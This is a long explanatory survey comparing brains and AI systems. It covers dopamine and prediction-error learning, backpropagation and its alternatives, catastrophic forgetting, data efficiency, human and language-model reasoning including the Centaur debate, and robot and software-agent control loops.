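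Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine does not signal a reward prediction error. On their account, an animal that receives a reward looks back at what came before it and learns whether a cue precedes reward more often than expected by chance. Looking back from reward to cue can give a different answer from looking forward from cue to reward. For example, juice may follow every tone even though only half of the juice is preceded by a tone.

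Jeong and colleagues compared the two accounts in eleven tests on mice. In one, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sugar solution at random times, on average every 12 seconds. A reward prediction error should be largest at first, when the sugar is a complete surprise, and then fall slightly. Instead, the dopamine response rose. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were probably not just gradually discovering that they liked sugar. In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a learned cue and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue did not shrink as temporal-difference learning predicts.

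The main experimental reply came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to associate a cue with a reward, then gave them extra rewards that did not follow that cue. The dopamine response to the original cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different cue preceded them. The backward-looking account has trouble explaining this difference, because the original cue did not precede the extra rewards in either case. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that dopamine does signal prediction errors, provided that researchers calculate them from what the animal believes is happening in the task. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes this reading,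 on the grounds that mice may come to treat two cues for the same reward as alike, so that every cued reward still follows what is, to the mice, the same kind of cue.

More recent work has strengthened both sides. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of mice on the same tone and sugar reward, with gaps of either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice needed about 94 trials before they licked in anticipation with the short gap, but only about 9 with the long gap. Removing nine out of ten trials therefore made no measurable difference to the total time they took to learn. Ordinary temporal-difference models have no rule that raises the learning rate in proportion to the gap, though an engineer could add one. Explaining why the rate should follow the gap is harder, but Burke and colleagues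 say the backward-looking account does so naturally.

On the other side, *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, a June 2026 news report in The Transmitter, describes unpublished mouse data from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. In these data, a circuit of just two types of neuron appears to calculate the prediction error. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) also describes a new study as confirming that dopamine drives learning through such an error. Reward prediction error still summarizes many dopamine recordings well. How the brain arrives at the signal is still disputed, but temporal-difference learning works in machines whichever side is right.

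### How backpropagation assigns credit

A reward prediction error is a single number. It can show that things went better than expected, but it is not enough on its own to determine which of a network's weights to change, out of what may be billions. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) compares this problem, called credit assignment, to working out which moves won or lost a game of chess.

A small network can show how backpropagation solves it. The network has one input, two hidden units (those between input and output) and one output. The input is 1 and the weights to the hidden units are 0.5 and 1, so their activities are 0.5 and 1. The weights from the hidden units to the output are 2 and −1, so the output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. The correct output is 1, so the error is 1.

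The output weights are easy to correct. Each changes by the learning rate times the error times the activity that came through it, so at a learning rate of 0.1, they rise by 0.05 and 0.1. The weights into the hidden units are harder to correct because the training example does not specify what those units should do. Backpropagation sends the error back through the output weights, giving the first hidden unit a signal of 1 × 2 = 2 and the second a signal of 1 × −1 = −1. This means the first unit should be more active and the second, which pushes the output down, less active. Their incoming weights therefore change by +0.2 and −0.1. (The full formula also multiplies by the slope of each unit's function, which is 1 here.) After all four changes, the output is 0.625 and the error has fallen to 0.375. In a deeper network, backpropagation repeats the same step layer by layer.

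Etter lists several reasons why neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation. The backward signal must travel through exact copies of the forward weights, 2 and −1 in the example. Synapses generally carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections and a way to keep the two sets equal. The error for each unit also depends on the output of the whole network, and there is no obvious way for that information to reach a synapse deep in the brain. Finally, backpropagation separates using the network from training it. The program runs forward, stores every unit's activity, and then runs backward to change the weights, whereas an animal learns while it sees and acts.

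### Learning rules a brain might be able to use

Exact copies are unnecessary. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights, while sign symmetry keeps only the sign of each forward weight. The methods compare as follows on the small network above, with 1 and 1 as the random backward weights.

| Method | Backward weights | Change to the weights into the hidden units | Error after one step |
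|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2, −1 | +0.2, −0.1 | 0.375 |
| Sign symmetry | 1, −1 | +0.1, −0.1 | 0.58 |
| Feedback alignment | 1, 1 | +0.1, +0.1 | 0.76 |

The exact errors depend on the size of the backward weights, so the direction of the changes matters more. Feedback alignment moves the second hidden unit the wrong way, but the error still falls because the output weights are also learning. The second output weight rises from −1 to −0.9, slightly closer to its backward weight of 1. Over many examples, the forward weights tend to roughly align with the random backward weights, and the backward signals become more useful. Etter also describes target propagation, which sends back a desired activity for each layer instead of an error. Later versions perform nearly as well as backpropagation on some image tasks.

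Predictive coding starts from a theory of perception, which Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) describe in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. In this theory, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and only the mismatch passes upwards. They add that the direct evidence from neurons is still contested. As a learning method, predictive coding lets the network's activity settle before any weight changes. Each weight then changes according to the activity and mismatch at its own two ends, so no separate backward pass is needed.

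Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, that this order has its own advantage. In what they call prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it should have had, then changes its weights to make that activity more likely. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day an ear injury stops it hearing the water, though it can still smell the salmon. Backpropagation, in correcting the error in sound, also weakens the shared pathway from the sight of the river, so the bear's expectation of salmon fades. With prospective configuration, the shared activity drops first. This leaves the smell under-predicted, so the weights leading to smell increase to compensate, and the bear still expects salmon.

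It is not yet clear how well these methods work in large networks. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that feedback alignment and versions of target propagation did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Sign symmetry has done better on ImageNet, and Etter reports that it approaches the accuracy of backpropagation in some cases. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding matched backpropagation in smaller convolutional networks but fell behind as they added layers. Francesco Innocenti and colleagues then trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers in *μPC* (2025) by changing how the network scales its signals with depth. This removed one barrier, but the tests were simple image classification tasks, far from the scale of a modern language model. Etter's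 November 2025 survey still ranks backpropagation as the best method for training artificial networks.

The brain may also combine kinds of signal that engineers use separately. Etter describes a circuit in the cortex in which one type of inhibitory cell blocks the branches where an excitatory neuron receives feedback. When something rewarding or important happens, a second type silences the first, which lets the synapses on those branches change. A signal broadcast across the brain could determine when learning happens, while local activity determines which synapses change. Researchers have modelled such circuits but have not finished building them into deep networks.

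### Forgetting and replay

Backpropagation adjusts weights to reduce the current error, even if earlier tasks depend on those weights, so learning a new task can erase earlier learning. For example, a unit might add two weighted inputs. In task A, both inputs are on and the output should be 1, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 work. In task B, only the first input is on and the output should be 0. Training on B lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged because its input was off. The unit now gets B right, but its output for A has dropped to 0.5.

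The unit can do both tasks if its weights are 0 and 1, and alternating between the tasks moves the weights toward these values. Training on A again raises them to 0.25 and 0.75, and training on B returns the first to 0. Another round brings them to 0 and 0.875, and further rounds bring them closer to 0 and 1. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the same kind of forgetting in a larger network. After they taught it to add one to small numbers, training it to add two destroyed most of what it had learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

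James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested in 1995 that the brain avoids losing old knowledge as it learns by having two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records individual events quickly. The cortex learns slowly and picks up what many events have in common. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, mixed with older material. They illustrated the benefit of mixing with a network that already knew facts about birds and fish. When they taught it only about penguins, which are birds that swim and cannot fly, it learned quickly but its knowledge of other animals got worse. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned more slowly but kept its old knowledge. The theory also fits the fact that people with damage to the hippocampus often keep old memories but struggle to form new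 ones.

The deep Q-network, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2015, uses replay in a similar way. It learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score, using temporal-difference errors to train a convolutional network. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order keeps fitting the network to the last few seconds of play. The program therefore stored the last million frames and trained on small random batches of them. It averaged about 317 points on Breakout with replay and about 10 without it.

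The deep Q-network's replay only partly resembles the brain's. The network stored exact recordings and drew from them with equal probability, but according to Zador and colleagues, the brain keeps mainly what was striking or attended to, and sleep helps it discard what is unlikely to be useful. The network also stopped replaying when its training ended.

A network trained on many tasks in sequence can become worse at learning new ones, even when it no longer needs its old knowledge. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two categories of photograph apart. They tested the networks only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower the scores. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a network with no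 hidden layers achieves. Over time, many units had stopped responding to any input and the weights had grown large, which left the networks less able to change.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a very small share of the least useful units to fresh random weights, which preserved the ability to learn. This loosely resembles the brain, where, as Zador and colleagues note, connections form and disappear and some new neurons appear in adulthood. But continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting, so a system that learns throughout its life would need to solve both problems.

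### What a deployed system keeps

Most companies avoid these problems by not letting a deployed network learn. Zador and colleagues contrast a doctor, who improves with each patient, with an image classifier moved to a new hospital. Its accuracy falls because the scanners and patients differ, and it cannot correct itself. Likewise, a self-driving car that encounters an unfamiliar junction learns from it only when engineers combine data from the whole fleet and send out a new version.

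A language model can still use new information without changing its weights. If a user writes that her office has moved to Leeds, the sentence becomes part of the context, the text that the network processes before each reply, and the model can give directions to Leeds for the rest of the conversation. Zador and colleagues compare the context to fast weights, brief changes in synapses that could hold recent events. The developer can also connect the model to external memory. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents and copies relevant passages into the context. Several chat services now save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so the new address may remain available after the first conversation ends. But if the program fails to fetch the note, the model will answer without the new address.

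To change the weights, developers must train the model further. They usually do this away from the live system, and it can damage earlier knowledge. Zador and colleagues say that all of this simulates memory without implementing learning. That judgement fits the weights better than it fits the whole system, since people with poor memories can manage well with a notebook even though it is outside their brains. But notes do not supply practice. Seeing fifty cases of a rare disease changes how a doctor looks at the next one. Saved notes on those cases help a model only as far as it can find them, fit them into its context and use them there.

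When a language model's weights are fixed, a user's correction may not last beyond the conversation. A colleague who is told she misread an invoice will probably read the next one correctly, but a language model may get the rest of the conversation right and repeat the mistake in a new one. Fixed weights also keep test results useful for longer. A hospital that has measured a classifier's errors can expect similar errors next month, as long as its patients and equipment stay the same and the supplier has not replaced the model.

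### How much data each kind of learner needs

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the estimate behind the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta says it trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. Since a token is somewhat shorter than a word on average, that is roughly a hundred thousand times as much language.

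Language models seem able to learn grammar from much less text than the largest models are trained on. Entrants to the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, could use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The organisers reported that the winning designs outperformed models trained on trillions of words. However, the tests covered grammar and basic language understanding, not the wide factual knowledge that larger models also pick up. Many entrants also trained their models on the same text far more times than a child hears any sentence. From 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation generally did better. None of the entries trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models, so the round gave no evidence that children learn language efficiently because they can see what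 people are talking about.

A study of one child further supports that idea. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a boy wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match frames from the video with the words spoken at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's own surroundings, it chose the correct picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%.

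This shows that some word meanings can be learned from a small part of one child's experience without any built-in knowledge of language, but not that the child learned them in the same way. The network received written transcripts, so it never had to pick out words from a stream of sound. Its vocabulary test covered only 22 categories. Its accuracy fell to about 35% on pictures of objects against a plain background.

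Comparisons of how much data animals and networks need also depend on when the counting starts. Zador and colleagues observe that a child can recognise dogs after a handful of examples, while language models need nearly the whole internet. But a child who meets her first dog has already had many months of sight, sound and touch, which a count of words leaves out. A network that has finished its general training can also learn a new category from very few examples, as some of the retrained vision models did from a single labelled image.

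Zador and colleagues describe the genome as the product of countless evolutionary trials, which may give the brain a useful structure before it learns anything. An artificial network usually starts from random weights, so on this view its training has to cover both evolution and childhood, and comparing that training with childhood alone is unfair.

The objection is sound, but the size of the genome limits it. Human DNA has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters, or about 750 megabytes of information, while the weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 16 gigabytes in their usual format. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so even if the entire genome only described connections, it would have about one bit for every 17,000 of them. The genome can hold rules for growing a brain and for learning, but it is far too small to list the strength of every connection. It also cannot contain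 the vocabulary of English, which is far too recent. Evolution's contribution therefore looks more like the engineers' choice of design and learning method than like the training text. Zador and colleagues propose growing artificial networks from such compact developmental rules, hoping that the networks would then need less data.

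## How people and language models reason

People and language models can use what they have learned to answer questions nobody taught them to answer. Cognitive scientists disagree about how people do this, and so about how closely language models resemble them. Some think people reason with structured models of cause and effect, which systems that only match patterns lack. Others think people mostly match patterns too. Much of the recent evidence comes from giving people and language models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

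### Causal models and pattern matching

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argued that AI systems needed to do more than recognise patterns. It proposed that machines should build causal models of the world, start from a basic understanding of physics and of other people's minds, and combine familiar parts into new ideas so that they could learn new tasks quickly. Someone with a causal model of a falling glass knows that whether it breaks depends on how fragile it is and how hard the floor is, so she can work out that it is more likely to break on tile than on carpet. She can apply the same model to a vase she has never seen fall.

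An abstract model of compass directions should work the same way for any object. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of him. The same is true of a painting north of Ali, so a person who applies such a model should find questions about the city and the painting equally easy.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) defend the rival view that people and networks both respond to the whole of a situation, including details that should make no difference, by relating it to patterns they already know. For example, a painting brings to mind a room, where people rarely think about north and south, while Chicago brings to mind a map. The patterns can be quite abstract, so relating a situation to them involves more than linking words that often occur together. Lupyan had earlier found that people who can state the rule for even numbers sometimes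 call 798 odd, and that many who classify it correctly still say it is "less even" than 400.

### The soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 short scenarios about everyday events, each with a missing word or phrase and two options for filling it. They tested 46 language models and 142 people, with each person answering 55 scenarios. People averaged 71% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. People did well when an action had its usual effect and worse when it had none. For example, they were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object's state and 79% of the time when it left the state unchanged.

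Three of the scenarios involve soup and a stove:

| Scenario | Correct answer | How people did |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___. | warmer | Mostly right |
| The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___. | colder | Often wrong |
| The soup is on the ___. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | table | Mostly right |

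A person could answer all three questions with one simple causal model, in which a stove heats what is on it and hot soup anywhere else cools down. People who used that model consistently would not get the third question right and the second wrong. Pattern matching can explain the difference. Soup and a stove that has just been turned on usually go with "warmer", which is the wrong answer to the second question. The third question already contains the word "colder", which steers people away from the stove. The language models also tended to get the second question wrong.

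Changing the food had an even larger effect. While 79% of people correctly said that coffee on a table would get colder, fewer than 1% said the same about stew. Coffee often cools on a table, whereas people usually think of stew as cooking on a stove.

A result below 1% is too far below chance to be explained by confusion alone. Nearly everyone must have understood the stew scenario in the same way, perhaps assuming that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. Someone who assumes this is using a causal model that includes Ali's intentions to fill in a step the text leaves out. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous and asked only for the more likely option, but that does not rule out this reading.

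The compass questions are less open to this objection. People answered them correctly 58% of the time for nearby objects such as paintings and 64% of the time for distant places such as cities. They also did worse with nearby objects when asked what was in front of or behind someone, at 67% compared with 75%. If the reason for the compass result were that paintings suggest rooms, nearby objects should have had an advantage in those questions. The content of a question clearly affects people's answers, but it is harder to say why in each case.

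When people in a second group saw questions they had answered incorrectly earlier in the session, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them, so the errors were not just carelessness. The models' errors followed a similar pattern. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, was right only 61% of the time, but the kinds of question it got wrong most often were largely the ones people did too. The correlation across question types was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match on individual questions was looser, though simple measures of how often words occur together did not account for that match.

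### Removing parts of the model

Similar errors can have different causes, so Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside the models. They wanted to know which attention heads respond to the content of a scenario and which respond to its abstract structure. For each question, they wrote three versions that changed only the content, such as replacing the painting with a mountain, and three that changed the correct answer, such as replacing "north" with "south". They then copied a head's activity from one version into the model's run on the original question and measured the effect on:

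D = score for the correct answer − score for the incorrect answer

Suppose D is 4 on the original question. Copying in one head's activity from the mountain version lowers D to 1, a change of 3. Copying in the same head's activity from the "south" version lowers it to 3.5, a change of 0.5. This head is more sensitive to content than to structure. The researchers averaged these changes over all the questions and ranked the heads. For many of the models, they estimated the changes with a shortcut that counts only a head's direct influence on the output.

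The models contained both kinds of head, but the activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which questions people would get right. The researchers then switched off increasing numbers of heads (ablation). Switching off just a few content-sensitive heads made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same pattern held across the 15 models they tested this way.

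This is good evidence that content-sensitive heads help produce the human-like answers. However, those heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them also disrupts the information that reaches later layers. Ablating them reduced the models' accuracy more than the other ablations did, and some of the lost resemblance to people may come from this general damage. Comparing the results with ablations of random heads from the same layers would help separate the two effects.

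The causal evidence also covers only the models. Nobody switched off the corresponding parts of a person's brain, and nobody knows which parts those would be. For people, the argument depends on how closely their answers resemble the models' answers, which is the kind of evidence the ablations were meant to improve on. Studdiford and Lupyan do not claim that people lack causal models. A person who gets the painting question wrong can usually stop, think it through and see the mistake.

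### Logic problems and the content effect

Psychologists have known for decades that content affects reasoning even when the problem is purely logical. In a task Peter Wason devised, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. A person has to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a D has a 3 on the other side. The answer is D and 7, because only a D with a number other than 3 breaks the rule. Many people choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. They check the person with the beer and the person who is too young, which is logically the same as choosing D and 7.

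Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave language models this task and two others in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). One of the others was to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, "all roses need water" and "all flowers need water" do not prove that all roses are flowers, but it is easy to think they do because the conclusion is true. Like people, the models were more accurate when what they had learned about the world supported the logically correct answer.

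This fits the pattern-matching view, but it is also compatible with the causal-modelling view, because people may know the abstract rule and fail to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do in principle, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Errors alone are not enough to tell which of the two is at fault.

### Knowing a language and reasoning in it

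A fluent answer can make a language model seem better at reasoning than it is. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum, 2023) distinguishes formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. A model with only formal competence could write "the soup gets colder" grammatically without knowing when the sentence is true.

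In people, language and thought depend on different parts of the brain. *Large Language Models* (2023), an essay on the debate about machine understanding, gives the example of aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage. Some people with aphasia can no longer form sentences properly but can still solve logic puzzles, compose music and work out what others are thinking. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to separating language and thought too sharply. Even if they use separate mechanisms in an adult brain, they may not have developed separately, and language may shape thinking in ways that tests for aphasia do not measure.

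Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had largely mastered formal competence but that their functional competence was patchy. The second judgement was about the models of 2023 and is now out of date for many tasks. The distinction is still useful, because good grammar is no evidence of good reasoning in any model. It is less clear whether models separate the two kinds of competence internally, as brains do. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) discusses a suggestion that they would reason better if they did.

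### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Most language models resemble people as a by-product of learning from human writing. In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues described Centaur, a model they had trained specifically to predict what people do, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. A typical session describes two slot machines, then lists each choice and the points it won. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, keeping its original weights fixed and adjusting only a small set of added weights.

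They tested Centaur on people whose data it had not seen, using a score called the negative log-likelihood:

score = average of −ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person made, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the choice people made. The original Llama scored 0.58 (about 56%) and specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

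Centaur also did well on some experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets, and another added a third slot machine to a game that had two. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, but several groups of psychologists disagreed.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

People often repeat their last choice or alternate between options, so a model could predict many choices from earlier ones without processing the task. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that this accounts for much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models. They found that Centaur could beat those models even when the text contained no task, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks when the earlier choices were removed.

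Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks where it had done especially well. When they replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the list of earlier choices, it still beat the specialised models on two. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

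The false instruction is a weaker test than it seems. The text after it still described a participant pressing other keys, so a sensible person predicting the next choice would ignore the instruction too. Centaur also predicted choices significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it must use some of the information about the task.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined this over a wider range of tasks. They trained smaller models on the same data as Centaur and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

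R = (guessing score − score with information removed) / (guessing score − original score)

With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If a model scores 0.44 on the full text and 0.48 without the instructions, R is (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or 0.84. R also averaged 0.84 in their experiments when they removed the instructions. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12, slightly worse than guessing. When little remained except the earlier choices, R fell to −0.26. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two tasks of this kind that they had examined, but not on average.

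These experiments tested models related to Centaur, not Centaur itself. The altered text was also unlike anything the models had seen in training, which may be why they did worse than guessing. A model trained from the start on earlier choices alone would probably do better. Even so, the results make it unlikely that models of this type ignore the task altogether.

### Predicting choices and producing them

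Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person for a whole experiment. Suppose someone chooses the same slot machine 55 times, notices it has stopped paying, and chooses the other one 45 times. A rule that predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule is used to generate the choices, it never switches machines.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur both on predicting a player's choices and on playing by itself. In one game, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until they swapped after 50 turns. Centaur was good at predicting the choices of a simulated learner that followed the Rescorla–Wagner rule. But when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machine. The original Llama predicted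 the choices less well but adapted more like the simulated learner.

The two groups reached different conclusions about Centaur's play in another slot-machine game, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned a similar score, averaging 54.1 points to their 52.8. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often it chose the better machine as the game went on and found that it did not change its behaviour with the number of turns as people do. Both findings can be true, because different sequences of choices can produce similar totals. Centaur also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

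Science (2025) reported in a news story that critics had found Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond impossibly fast. According to figures from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers in a repost of the story, Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and respond in one millisecond. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model behaves this way because nothing in it imposes the basic limits of a human mind.

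### What accurate prediction can show

Bowers and colleagues also point out that a prediction can succeed without explaining anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that a model like Centaur would probably fit any data with enough regularity, whether or not a mind produced it.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call inferring a human-like process from human-like results the "ascription fallacy". They tested other language models on a two-stage choice game that Binz and colleagues had used as evidence for their model, Centaur. These other models had no special training on human choices, only a description of the task retrieved from documents, yet some fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. If quite different systems can fit the behaviour equally well, the fit cannot show which of them, if any, works as people do.

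Binz and colleagues argue that Centaur can help researchers find explanations, in response to the charge that it explains nothing. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to describe people's strategy. In its description, people counted the positive ratings and used the best expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule missed, where people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting ratings and following the best expert. The mixture predicted choices about as well as Centaur and was simple enough to understand. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*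 (2026) reports that the researchers have since developed this kind of step-by-step refinement further.

Centaur can reasonably be used this way even if it does not think like a person. Oh and Gobet recommend using their own models similarly, to estimate how much of people's behaviour can be predicted at all. If such a model predicts much better than a theory, the theory is missing something. The estimate is reliable only for the kinds of experiment used in training. On 18 new experiments, only 3 of their 14 trained models did better than the best model without this training.

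A good fit alone would not show that a person and a model share a process. The model would also have to behave like a person when it makes its own choices, fail under the same new conditions as people do, and have internal steps that correspond to something measured in people. Centaur has met the first two requirements only in part, and the third remains largely untested.

### Reasoning models

The most capable models are becoming less like people in that they avoid many human mistakes. On Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models' answers were also worse at predicting which questions people would get wrong. Both companies have since released newer models, so these scores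 are not an upper limit.

DeepSeek-R1 still somewhat resembled people in that it tended to write more before answering the questions that people found harder, although the length of this text does not show that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the internal workings of these two models, so they do not know whether the improvement came from more abstract causal models or from better pattern matching. They think the improvement may come from training that helps a model find the right level of abstraction for each task.

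Binz and many of his colleagues found a similar trade-off in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They compiled a dataset 3.5 times the size of Centaur's and used it to compare models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training, including training for step-by-step reasoning, consistently made models worse at predicting human behaviour, whatever their size or family. Such training rewards correct answers, so it does little to preserve the errors that people make. How easy a user finds a question is therefore a weaker guide to whether a reasoning model will answer it correctly, even though the model makes fewer mistakes overall.

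## How animals, robots and software agents act

People and other animals perceive, learn and reason largely to act. They act in a loop, sensing their surroundings, predicting what will happen next, moving, and correcting the movement when the result differs from the prediction. Robots and software agents run similar loops with some parts missing. Engineers and users decide what these machines should pursue, whereas an animal's body sets many of its needs.

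### Sensing, predicting, acting and correcting

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models. Engineers make one by further training a vision-language model on robot data until it outputs movements (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). A software agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, the tool carries it out, and the result enters the model's context as text.

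A person picking up an egg sees it, feels where her arm is, and feels the shell against her fingers. A fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, which detect pressure, texture and slip, according to Zador and colleagues. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that works from camera images, the robot's joint positions and its instructions, with no sense of touch. The model receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, whereas most models of this kind receive only the current images, so they can lose track of an object that goes out of view. A software agent repairing a billing program receives exact text, such as an error message, but only what its tools report, so it would miss a customer's complaint by phone.

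Animals predict changes in their own bodies as well as in their surroundings. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had begun to compensate for the expected drop.

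Few robot models predict what they will sense next. Kadam and Parsa compare 22 and find only two that do. One is π0.7, which can use a second network to generate an image of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. The main network uses this image more as a goal than as a forecast. A language model can often predict what a command will print, because its training text contains many commands and their results. But the basic loop of a software agent does not require it to predict the result of each action first.

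Large models may produce new output only a few times a second, while a robot arm needs tens of commands a second. Engineers therefore have the model plan movements in chunks. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, π0.7 plans 50 steps, or one second of movement, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new plan. In simpler systems, the robot pauses after each chunk while the model computes the next. Software agents rarely face this problem, since a file stays where it is while the model computes its next action.

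Animals correct their movements at several speeds. When a person turns her head, a reflex moves her eyes the other way within about 10 milliseconds, which keeps her view steady. If new glasses make the reflex too strong or too weak, the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, adjusts it over hours or days. On π0.7's robots, a simple controller keeps the joints on the planned path, but if a shirt slips from the gripper, the robot cannot respond until a new plan accounts for the slip, perhaps half a second later. A software agent can read an error message, change its code and run it again. Both the robots and the software agent usually lack the slow adjustment, because their weights stay fixed while they work.

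### Bodies that do part of the work

Zador and colleagues attribute part of animals' skill to the way their bodies and brains evolved together. When a fly moves forward, nearby objects sweep across its eyes faster than distant ones, and when it turns, the whole scene shifts together. The fly's visual system is tuned to the patterns its way of flying produces. Some neurons respond best to the pattern from a particular turn, so the fly can detect that turn without first identifying the objects around it.

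Springy limbs also simplify control. A tendon stretches when an animal's foot lands and springs back as the foot leaves the ground, which saves energy and reduces the number of commands the nervous system sends. On uneven ground, the limb gives way slightly before the nervous system could respond. Most robots are rigid, partly because rigid bodies are easier to describe mathematically, and separate teams often design the body and the controller. Zador and colleagues say this is why robots repeat precise movements well but adapt poorly to unfamiliar objects and surfaces.

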